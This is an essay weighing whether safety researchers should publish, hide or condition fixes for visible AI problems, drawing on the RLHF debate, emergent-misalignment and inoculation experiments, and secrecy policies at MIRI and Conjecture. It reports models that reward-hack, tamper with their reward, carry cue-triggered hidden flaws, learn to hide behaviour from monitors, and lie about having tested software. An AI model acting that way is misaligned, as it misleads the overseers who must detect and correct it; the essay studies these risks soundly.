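The main reply in the comments is apparently by Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, since Christiano refers to "Oliver's comments". Habryka could not understand how anyone could call RLHF unimportant to profits just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities research.

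Habryka also rejected the claim that others would soon have done the same. He said that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka countered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI.

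Part of the disagreement disappeared when they compared definitions. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. They still differed on how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result:

| Cause | Time by which AGI comes sooner | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days | Christiano |
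| 2% to 5% more AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks, or less than 1 if the increase lasts one year | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought much of the new money would go directly to research on AGI. He guessed that it would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, though he stressed how uncertain this was. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The rest of the difference comes from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and from a guess that one year's increase would lead to further increases. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact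 by half.

RLHF is responsible for only part of these effects of ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks on his original estimate. The researchers who developed RLHF early are responsible for less than that if someone else would have developed it a year or two later.

All of these numbers are guesses, and another commenter thought Habryka's total for AI investment was far too high, suggesting about $50 billion for all the major companies together. The commenter reasoned that if each of four large technology companies had invested $50 billion in 2023, each would have needed about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. If the lower total is right, an extra $10 billion would be a fifth of it. It would be harder to believe that one product had caused so large an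 increase, but if it had, AGI would arrive sooner than either estimate implies.

How much harm a lost week does depends on when it would have occurred. Christiano argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did little harm, because in 2018 few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk. If everything after the awakening also happens a week earlier, the only week lost is one from that early period. Extra investment after the awakening does more harm, because it shortens the period when many more people are working on safety. Most of the weeks in Habryka's estimate come from this later period.

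Besides the lost weeks, Habryka was most worried about the number of companies in the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI laboratories, and thought governments would struggle to regulate AI once both companies were committed to it. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and a series of startling products might increase public support for such rules.

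### Whether a chatbot without RLHF would have failed

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. Only the later one was trained with full RLHF, and the differences he saw were real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

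Habryka thought imitation would have been much harder to control. A company has to stop a public chatbot from saying outrageous things, which he believed had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

Microsoft seemed to provide a test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next best technique. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more imitation training and no RLHF, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT did.

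The strongest reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through full RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, where some users planted pages to provoke it. It therefore differed from ChatGPT in several ways, and the claim that it lacked RLHF was only a guess.

Still, the episode exposed a weakness in Christiano's comparison. A benchmark measures how well a model answers typical questions, while a company worries about the worst answers hostile users can extract. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones. If so, the two OpenAI models could look similar on a benchmark even though a company would have dared to release only one as a public chatbot.

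### Evidence since 2023

In May 2024, Patel asked Schulman in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools. Schulman replied that training GPT-3.5 once on human-written answers would not have been enough. Several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, though with considerable work. As a co-founder of OpenAI, Schulman has little reason to make ChatGPT sound easy to copy, so his answer is fairly good evidence for Christiano's view.

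But the alternative that Schulman describes also depends on human feedback, and he says it looks more like reinforcement learning than ordinary imitation does. OpenAI had done something similar with text-davinci-002, which learned from model answers that reviewers had rated highly. So without RLHF, companies would probably have used a similar method, and something like ChatGPT would have appeared somewhat later, though it is unclear from the interview how much later.

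Schulman's account of GPT-4 supports Habryka more. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT. The first versions that followed instructions sometimes gave amazing answers, but they also invented facts and produced "pretty unhinged outputs". Schulman considered the model "not quite ready for prime time". Although the initial training had given GPT-4 most of its abilities, OpenAI still had to work on its behaviour before selling it, and released it to the public in March 2023.

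The same account makes Sydney weaker evidence for RLHF in particular. OpenAI had used its usual process, which included reinforcement learning, to train the early, unhinged versions of GPT-4 to follow instructions, so a chatbot can evidently behave strangely even after such training. According to Schulman, training on conversations helped a great deal, because people have a clearer idea of how a helpful assistant should behave than of how a model should complete text.

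In May 2024, the current version of GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on the Elo scale, a chess rating system also used to compare chatbots. That lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, which includes RLHF, better data and other techniques. This is consistent with Christiano's prediction that RLHF would matter more to companies over time, but it makes it harder to treat work on RLHF as a minor influence on commercial AI.

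### Hiding a flaw instead of removing it

Wentworth objects to RLHF on the grounds that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. The objection is about masking, which removes the visible signs of a flaw while the flaw remains, and not about release dates.

RLHF can mask flaws because it rewards whatever people approve of. This makes the model better when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but otherwise it favours answers that look good. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites a well-known early case in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so the people watching thought it had succeeded.

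The problem of slightly bad advice in the biology example could get worse in the same way. Raters cannot check the advice, so they would have to judge it by its clarity and confidence. RLHF would then make the advice more persuasive without making it more accurate, and the laboratory's testers would find its flaws even harder to notice.

Christiano replies that researchers can still study the flaws by training a model without RLHF, or by having a weak judge train it and a stronger judge check the results. He thinks RLHF even helps, because it produces realistic examples of models that mislead the people judging them. This works in a laboratory where somebody is looking for the flaws, but it is less help to a manager who sees only the finished product and its test results.

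He also doubts that leaving flaws visible would lead to better solutions, because companies that ran into a problem RLHF could fix would use RLHF later or find a cruder remedy. He thinks the objection is unreasonably optimistic about how far superficial problems push people towards deep fixes. ChatGPT's development offers some support for his view. Early versions claimed to have sent emails or called taxis, which they could not do. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI corrected this with only about 30 examples, and that the model also became more honest about limits the examples did not cover. A company with such an easy remedy is unlikely to rethink how it trains its models.

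But this answers only the worry that people will stop looking for better methods. They may keep looking and still miss a flaw because the model no longer shows it. A commenter on Christiano's essay gave an imaginary example. Alice trains an AI that learns to tamper with the source of its own reward, so she adds a program that punishes it whenever it comes close, and the tampering stops. Bob objects that a more capable AI could acquire everything it needs to tamper later without doing anything the program would recognise as dangerous. Alice can't tell from her results whether he is right, because the tampering would stop either way.

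Training a model against any monitor carries the same danger, because the model can learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

Another critic argued that RLHF adds flaws by moving a model away from what people normally write, while a model that only predicts internet text stays close to it. Christiano answered that almost all the changes critics had pointed to come from the supervised training before RLHF, and he saw no reason to think that predicting web pages is especially safe. Wentworth's objection does not depend on whether RLHF adds flaws, because a training method can hide a flaw it did not create.

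### Experiments with deliberately flawed models

Researchers have since tested masking directly by giving a model a flaw and then trying to remove it. Their experiments build on an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained neither.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three ways of preventing this. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. They then asked similar questions with a cue from the harmful training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

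The team tried mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones. One mixture combined recipes for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient with ordinary recipes without fish. Another combined insecure code with helpful conversations. The team also tried training a model on insecure code first and helpful conversations afterwards, as a developer might do to try to repair a flawed model.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
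|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea, fishing or seafood |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

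Masking is clearest in the mixtures. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed how often GPT-4o misbehaved when the cue was present. A developer who tested only with the ordinary questions would have seen almost no misbehaviour at either level. Even 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers when the cue was present.

Repairing the model afterwards worked much better. The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of roughly 2,400, so the helpful conversations had removed nearly all the misbehaviour that the cue could reveal. As Dubiński and colleagues stress, the model still looked safer on the standard test than it was, but this result only weakly supports Wentworth, because the training shrank the flaw as well as hiding what was left of it.

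The models in these experiments all learned by imitating example answers rather than through RLHF, and the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples. The training was also small in scale compared with a company's. The results show that a model can pass a standard test and fail a similar one that contains a cue, but not how often RLHF leaves such flaws in commercial models.

### Remedies that worked, and their limits

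The third approach was inoculation prompting, which changes what the model learns from bad behaviour instead of removing the bad examples. The model is trained with an added instruction that the behaviour is acceptable or expected. Because the behaviour then fits the instruction, the model is less likely to generalise from it to a harmful character.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning, which makes the experiment more relevant to how companies train their models. The models learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by passing a programming test without solving the underlying problem. This made the models broadly misaligned, unless inoculation prompting was used to prevent it.

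The researchers also tried to get the same result by training models on artificial documents meant to shape their beliefs before they learned to cheat. Those models ended up more misaligned than the unprotected ones. Two remedies with the same purpose can therefore have opposite effects, and a company that picked whichever sounded more plausible could make its model worse.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can also leave a hidden flaw. In one experiment, they used a dataset designed to make a model adopt Hitler's persona when asked questions in a particular format. Without inoculation, the models gave his name in 31% of their answers to such questions. Most of the successfully inoculated models almost never did so, but when the researchers repeated the instruction from training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some models, even an instruction to do the opposite brought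 the persona back. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and the persona returned only when the prompt's wording was very close to that instruction, so a developer's small choices may matter a great deal.

The problem also shrank when GPT-4.1 learned from examples it had written itself, as models do in reinforcement learning. Repeating the inoculation instruction then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples, and harmless variations on the instruction no longer produced any. Including the model's written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues still think such methods may be worth using if developers know their limits.

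Testers can look for these flaws by adding cues from the training data to their questions, but they have to know what was in the data, and usually only the company's own staff can find that out. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* recommends that companies disclose training details that could reveal risks, so that auditors can take them into account. Such a rule would make masking less dangerous, because the people who have to approve a model would at least know where to look for hidden flaws.

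### Faster because useful, or faster because safe

Habryka and Dai both think that safety work can make dangerous AI arrive sooner. In Habryka's account, RLHF made a product more useful, which attracted money that sped up research. In Dai's account, a company is already holding a model back and releases it once a safety problem is fixed. The history of RLHF is mostly evidence about Habryka's account. OpenAI offered language models to outside developers before it had versions that followed instructions well, so GPT-3's release did not wait for RLHF.

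GPT-4's release comes closer to fitting Dai's account. OpenAI had a model with obvious faults in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after improving its behaviour. Better training methods might have shortened that wait. But unreliable answers also make a product hard to sell, so even a company with no interest in safety would have had a reason to wait. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how long a company would wait because of danger alone.

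The difference matters when deciding what to work on. A method that makes models more reliable or pleasant to use can speed up the whole industry even if no company is waiting for it. The filter for dangerous biology would attract few customers and little investment, so Habryka's objection barely applies to it. Dai's objection applies fully if the laboratory would have delayed the release without the filter.

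RLHF's rapid spread is encouraging for those who want safe methods to be cheap, but it spread because it improved the product. RLHF also shows that when a method trains a model to satisfy its judges, the number of companies using it is a poor measure of safety. A company can adopt such a method sincerely, see test results improve and release the model sooner, even though the same flaw remains and is harder to find. Filtering out harmful examples before training avoids teaching the model to hide harmful behavior, but the filter has to be thorough. In the experiments with insecure code, a remaining 5% was enough to leave a hidden flaw.

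## What withholding a fix can mean, and what it costs

A researcher who fears that her fix will bring a flawed model to the public sooner can respond in at least five ways:

1. Declining: she does not work on the visible problem.
2. Switching: she works on problems that decision-makers cannot see, or makes those problems easier to see.
3. Hiding: she finishes the fix and does not publish it.
4. Bargaining: she shares the fix only on conditions, such as a promise about the release date.
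5. Warning: she gives the fix away and publicises what it leaves unsolved.

Only hiding and bargaining keep back something that already exists. Warning keeps back nothing, but it responds to the same fear.

### Declining the work, or switching to something else

People can decline to work on visible problems without believing that a fix would speed up release. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explains that the research institute MIRI was not trying to make current AI systems more robust, because its researchers expected that even great progress of this kind would leave AGI too opaque to align.

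Soares and Yudkowsky later went further. MIRI's account of its 2023 strategy change reports that both men thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human cognition first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. One reader replied that mind uploading seems many decades away and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years away, so the smarter people would arrive too late without a very long halt to AI development.

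Declining to work on a fix takes nothing away from anyone, and a researcher can change her mind later. But declining achieves little by itself, because other people will work on the visible problem, and the time she saves is useful only if she spends it well. Dai advises switching to another problem, which at least gives her a use for that time.

The main drawback of switching is that she may not be able to tell whether her new work is any good. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, who had given up a lot of potential income to work on such problems, asked how anyone can distinguish people who are making something important understandable from people who are wasting their time. If outsiders could easily tell, the problem would not be illegible. Funders find it just as hard to tell, and the commenter noted that more money goes to legible problems.

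Another commenter described a research plan that partly avoids this difficulty. Researchers would work out how laboratories are most likely to attempt alignment and how that attempt will probably fail, then explain this clearly enough to reach the laboratories. Because a laboratory's plan is definite, other researchers can check whether the predicted failure would follow from it. This approach is much less useful for questions about metaethics, which may not appear in any laboratory's plans.

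### Research kept secret

MIRI has the best-documented policy of withholding results. In 2018 it began keeping most new research internal unless somebody explicitly decided to publish it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. One reason Soares gives is that MIRI's researchers were in a hurry and did not want to stop to explain half-formed ideas. Another is that they worried a better understanding of alignment could help people build more powerful AI.

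This worry had begun to limit what they thought about. Researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

Soares illustrates the danger with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation by giving every result a lower and an upper bound. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so it would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. Probability theory cannot recognise pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares wanted to distribute MIRI's results as widely as possible if they turned out like interval arithmetic, but he was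 much less sure about doing so if they turned out like probability theory.

A filter that removes dangerous biology from training data is closer to interval arithmetic. Soares's reasoning therefore favours publishing it, even though he wrote the best-known defence of nondisclosure. Dai worries instead that even a method that adds nothing to a model's abilities can remove the last reason to hold the model back. Interval arithmetic also counts against the view of a commenter on Dai's post, who thought that published work on hidden problems always ends up advancing capabilities.

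In 2018 Soares wrote that none of his colleagues expected MIRI's secret research to end soon. But MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes him saying that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research also stayed secret by default, though MIRI published some of it.

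Because the work was secret, researchers elsewhere could not examine the theory while it was being developed or help to diagnose the failure afterwards. This does not show that secrecy caused the failure, since very ambitious research usually fails. MIRI had expected to lose outside criticism, as well as potential recruits and donations. The loss of donations seems to have been tolerable, because MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, though more than two thirds of it came from a single funder, Open Philanthropy.

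The alignment start-up Conjecture set out more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which covers information that would help others build AGI sooner. The policy sorts projects into secret ones, which only selected individuals may know about, private ones, which are open to selected groups, and public ones. It also explains why few people should be told a secret. If each person in a 30-person organisation has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. The policy also asks employees to tell anyone who asks directly that the company hides some of its work, and why.

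Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, asks for much more secrecy than MIRI or Conjecture practised. She argues that far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that the builders have more money, so almost any published idea helps them more. She thinks a company like OpenAI would use a better understanding of its models to move faster towards disaster. She advises against drawing attention even to ideas already in circulation, because even a small increase in their spread does some harm.

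Leake admits that alignment becomes harder if researchers cannot communicate publicly, but she thinks it would still be possible. She also admits that no infrastructure exists for sharing such work privately. She advises people who struggle to keep their ideas to themselves to stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as playing a video game. This advice makes her argument hard to apply to a finished fix. If a thousand researchers all keep their methods secret, nobody can combine the methods, and a laboratory that wants to be careful has fewer to choose from.

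MIRI, Conjecture and Leake mainly fear helping people build more powerful AI. None of these policies was designed for a safety fix that works and gives no such help. Leake comes closest to Dai because she expects companies to use safety research to go faster. But even she does not describe withholding a fix for a known danger so that the danger keeps delaying a release.

### Why the recipient matters

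In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Andrew Critch (2024) argues that no technical advance in AI safety is good in itself, because whether it helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He argues that advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because a company that can make AI systems follow its wishes will ship products sooner and build better tools for its own developers.

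Critch asks researchers to form a social model, an explicit account of how people, companies and governments will use their results. He does not conclude that researchers should be secretive. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, because it helped people come to terms with AI. He also thinks faster progress can sometimes be safer, for instance if a delay would let computing power build up until a new discovery made it possible to use all of it at once.

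One reader objected that work on obedience can be worth doing even without such an account. If the world is more likely to be destroyed by an AI whose goals nobody can specify than by one that obeys the wrong people, making AI more obedient helps on average, even if it also speeds up AI development. This is a fair reply, but comparing the two dangers itself requires a rough social model, since the comparison depends on who will give the orders. Another reader thought that some technical work, such as alarming demonstrations and tests for dangerous capabilities, is almost always good because it makes people more careful.

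Following Critch's advice, the researcher with the biology fix would find out whether the laboratory has delayed a model before, which of its managers approve releases, and what else is still holding this model back. Depending on the answers, she might give the same method to one company immediately but ask another for a promise first.

### Whether somebody else would produce it anyway

Withholding a fix achieves little if someone else produces the same fix a few weeks later. Researchers have usually used this replaceability argument to defend publishing, as Christiano did when he argued that others would soon have developed RLHF without him. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) replies that few people work at the frontier of machine learning, so even a simple improvement can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, a small circle of people around the text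 game AI Dungeon knew that a model can do better if it writes out its reasoning step by step. According to Conjecture, the technique took a few years to become widely known, and laboratories then began training their models to use it.

Conjecture also argues that a small step taken early can bring disaster much closer, because progress is exponential for a time. This seems to exaggerate the effect of a single step. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months and a new method raises it by 5%. Capability then reaches every later level only about nine days sooner, even though the gap between the old and new curves keeps growing. If someone else would have found the same method six months later, that nine-day lead mostly disappears for levels reached after that. The early step matters more if it also speeds up later research.

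Its other reply is stronger. If every alignment researcher justifies a piece of work by saying that another would have done it anyway, they can all be wrong, since the others may be relying on the same excuse. So a researcher should ask how soon people who do not share her worries would produce the fix.

If a legible problem is holding up a valuable model, a large developer will probably find its own fix soon. OpenAI took four weeks over GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, which suggests how quickly this can happen, and the time may shrink further as AI systems do more of the engineering. An outsider who withholds a fix is therefore likely to delay a large developer by weeks, unless the method depends on unusual data or an idea that nobody else has had.

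The break-even example shows how much this weakens the case for withholding. If the developer has a 90% chance of waiting three months, publishing the fix raises total risk by 2.2 points. If its engineers would have had an equivalent method after one month, publishing raises the risk by only about 0.7 points, because withholding would have delayed the developer by a month at most. Now suppose the developer would keep its own method to itself, so less careful companies would be protected only if the fix were published. If their adopting it prevents a further 2 points of risk, publishing lowers total risk by about 1.3 points.

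Replaceability is a weaker objection to switching to problems that a laboratory cannot see. The laboratory has no engineers working on them, so an outsider is more likely to do work that nobody else would have done.

### The ethics of hiding a finished fix

The most natural moral objection to hiding a fix is that the people a dangerous model could harm did not agree to go unprotected so that a company would have a reason to wait. Defenders of hiding can answer that nobody outside the company is exposed while it holds the model back. If the company releases the model anyway, people are exposed and hiding the fix has failed to achieve its purpose. The objection is therefore strongest when hiding is useless, and a researcher who is unsure whether the company will wait has to take both possibilities seriously.

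To deal with this uncertainty, she could keep the fix ready and publish it as soon as the company announces that it will release the model without one. This might work for a filter on users' requests, which a company can add in days, but it would come too late for a filter on training data or for a model that anyone can download.

Conjecture's essay compares advancing AI capabilities to stealing, which most people accept only when the case for it is overwhelming, and warns that a merely plausible argument is not enough. Hiding a remedy from people in danger also looks wrong on its face, so the same standard applies, and a guess about how some executives will behave does not meet it.

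Declining to develop the fix has similar consequences for those people, but most of us judge it less harshly, partly because a researcher who declines can do other useful work. Someone who finishes a fix and hides it has spent months on it and gained only the option to release it later.

If only one researcher has the fix, she decides for everyone whether she publishes it or hides it, so the further complaint that one person should not make such a decision applies either way. If several researchers have it, the bias is towards publishing, because any one of them can publish it. Suppose publishing would do harm and five researchers have the same fix. If each independently has an 80% chance of recognising the harm and staying silent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Conjecture makes a similar point about capabilities, which a single group can advance without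 asking anyone else.

This gives each researcher a reason to consult the others before she publishes. It gives her much less reason to hide a fix on her own, because her silence changes nothing unless all the others stay silent too. Hiding a fix does at least let her put off publishing, which she cannot undo. Soares values being able to decide later because MIRI would understand its results better by then. He also notes that waiting leaves others less time to build on the work and makes them more likely to duplicate it.

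Secrecy also makes it harder to know whether the fix works. Attackers and rival researchers often find weaknesses that a method's inventor missed. If she publishes her method in an emergency after a year of secrecy, the laboratory may install it before anyone outside her group has tried to break it. A few trusted reviewers can reduce this danger, but each one makes a leak more likely.

The effect of withholding on a researcher's influence is less clear. MIRI kept most of its research secret from 2018, yet in 2023 its chief executive took part in one of the US Senate's forums on AI, where the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked participants for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's standing came largely from public argument, including a piece by Yudkowsky that was TIME magazine's most visited page for a week. Politicians may therefore listen to an organisation that hides its technical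 work, but engineers at a laboratory may be less forgiving. If a researcher withheld a fix for their problem, they may be less willing to listen when she later warns them about a hidden flaw.

### Setting conditions

MIRI and Conjecture have both planned for selective sharing. Soares wanted to keep the option of giving a result to the public, to other closed research groups, or only to groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Conjecture's private projects are open to selected groups. Choosing a trustworthy recipient is easier than bargaining with a laboratory, which would have to promise something in exchange, such as holding the model back for two more months or letting outsiders test it.

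The researcher's bargaining power depends on how much time the fix saves. If the laboratory could develop its own version in four weeks, it might agree to a two-week wait, because it would still save two weeks. It would have no reason to accept a three-month wait. A laboratory that was going to release the model immediately would reject any wait, so requiring one keeps the fix from the developers whose models most need it.

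Conditions that a developer can easily meet are more promising. The person withholding the fix could ask the developer to publish its test results, give outside researchers access to the model, or assign the engineers who would have built the fix to a less visible problem. A developer in a hurry might accept these conditions. But if it then broke its promise, she could not take the method back, and a lawsuit would probably end long after the release. A public promise is somewhat stronger, because employees and journalists can notice when the developer breaks it.

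A researcher who attaches conditions to a method must also keep it at least partly secret, since a laboratory will not accept conditions to get something it can read in a journal. Smaller companies therefore do not get the method unless she gives it to them on easier terms, and each one she tells makes the method more likely to leak to the laboratory she is bargaining with.

### Giving the fix with a warning

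Some researchers already give a mild warning when they publish a safeguard along with its limits, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology filter. A stronger warning means putting as much effort into publicising the remaining problem as into the fix, so that managers still have a reason to wait after the visible problem is gone.

Publishing the fix with a warning avoids most of the objections to hiding it. Careless developers get the fix, critics can test it, and the researcher keeps her reputation. It also fits Dai's view that making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it. But the warning has to be very persuasive if the laboratory was likely to wait. In the break-even example with a 90% chance of waiting, publishing prevents 0.5 points of risk but adds 2.7 points through lost waiting time. To break even, the warning would have to preserve the whole wait in about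 four out of five cases. If the chance of waiting is 70%, it would only have to do so in about 29% of cases.

A laboratory can also quote the fix in its announcement and leave out the warning. The researcher can make this harder by presenting the warning as something a manager can watch or measure, rather than in a limitations paragraph at the end of her paper.

### A cure for one kind of lie

Suppose a new model sometimes says it has tested a piece of software when it has not. A researcher has a cheap method that reliably stops these lies. The model might also deceive people in subtler ways that nobody can check for, such as choosing true facts that leave a false impression or being honest only when it suspects a test.

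The visible lies could well hold the model back, as misreported work helped to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Companies have little incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is not much use. As its alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a very strong incentive to deploy it. A model that has stopped telling obvious lies may be at this stage.

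| What the researcher does | If the laboratory would have waited | If the laboratory would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | Its engineers find their own cure, probably within weeks. | Users get a model that tells obvious lies. |
| Switches to testing for subtle deception | The wait gives her time, and a test might extend it. | A test may come too late for this model but help with the next. |
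| Hides the cure | The lies remain as a warning until the engineers remove them. | Users get the lies although a cure exists. |
| Bargains | The laboratory may accept a short wait or outside testing. | It rejects a wait but may accept outside testing. |
| Gives the cure with a warning | The release comes sooner unless the warning works. | Users get a model without the obvious lies. |

The case for hiding the fix is stronger here than in the biology example. A model's ability to help with a virus is little evidence of other flaws, but a model that lies about its tests may well deceive people in other ways. The visible lies are the only sign of this that a manager can understand, and the fix removes them. Researchers building a lie detector also need known lies to test it on.

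Even so, withholding the fix would preserve this sign only until the laboratory's engineers removed it themselves. They might use a worse method, such as training the model against a monitor, which could hide the lying instead of stopping it. A reliable fix from an outside researcher might leave less hidden deception than theirs. This is also an argument against declining to work on a fix, unless the researcher has something better to do.

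Switching would be better if she has a realistic chance of building a test for subtle deception. Suppose this deception carries a 10-point risk and she has a one-in-ten chance of building a test that leads to its removal. Her work then reduces risk by 1 point on average, as much as the fix in the break-even example does when the laboratory is equally likely to wait or to release. But if nobody has any idea how to build the test, her chance may be closer to one in a thousand, and working on the fix is the better use of her time. In that case, the laboratory would also achieve little by waiting.

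If she already has the cure, the most useful condition is probably that the laboratory keeps an untreated copy of the model, with its known lies, for outside researchers to study while users get the treated one. The laboratory would lose very little by this, so even one that refuses to wait might agree. The copy would need good security, since a thief would get a capable model with its flaws intact.

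She can prepare the warning before she hands anything over. She could train a small model to tell the same obvious lies and to mislead people in one subtle way she has chosen, then apply her fix and see what remains. If the subtle deception disappears too, her method does more than she thought, at least in a small model. If it remains, she can show the managers a model that has stopped lying about its tests but still misleads people, and ask how they would know whether theirs does the same.
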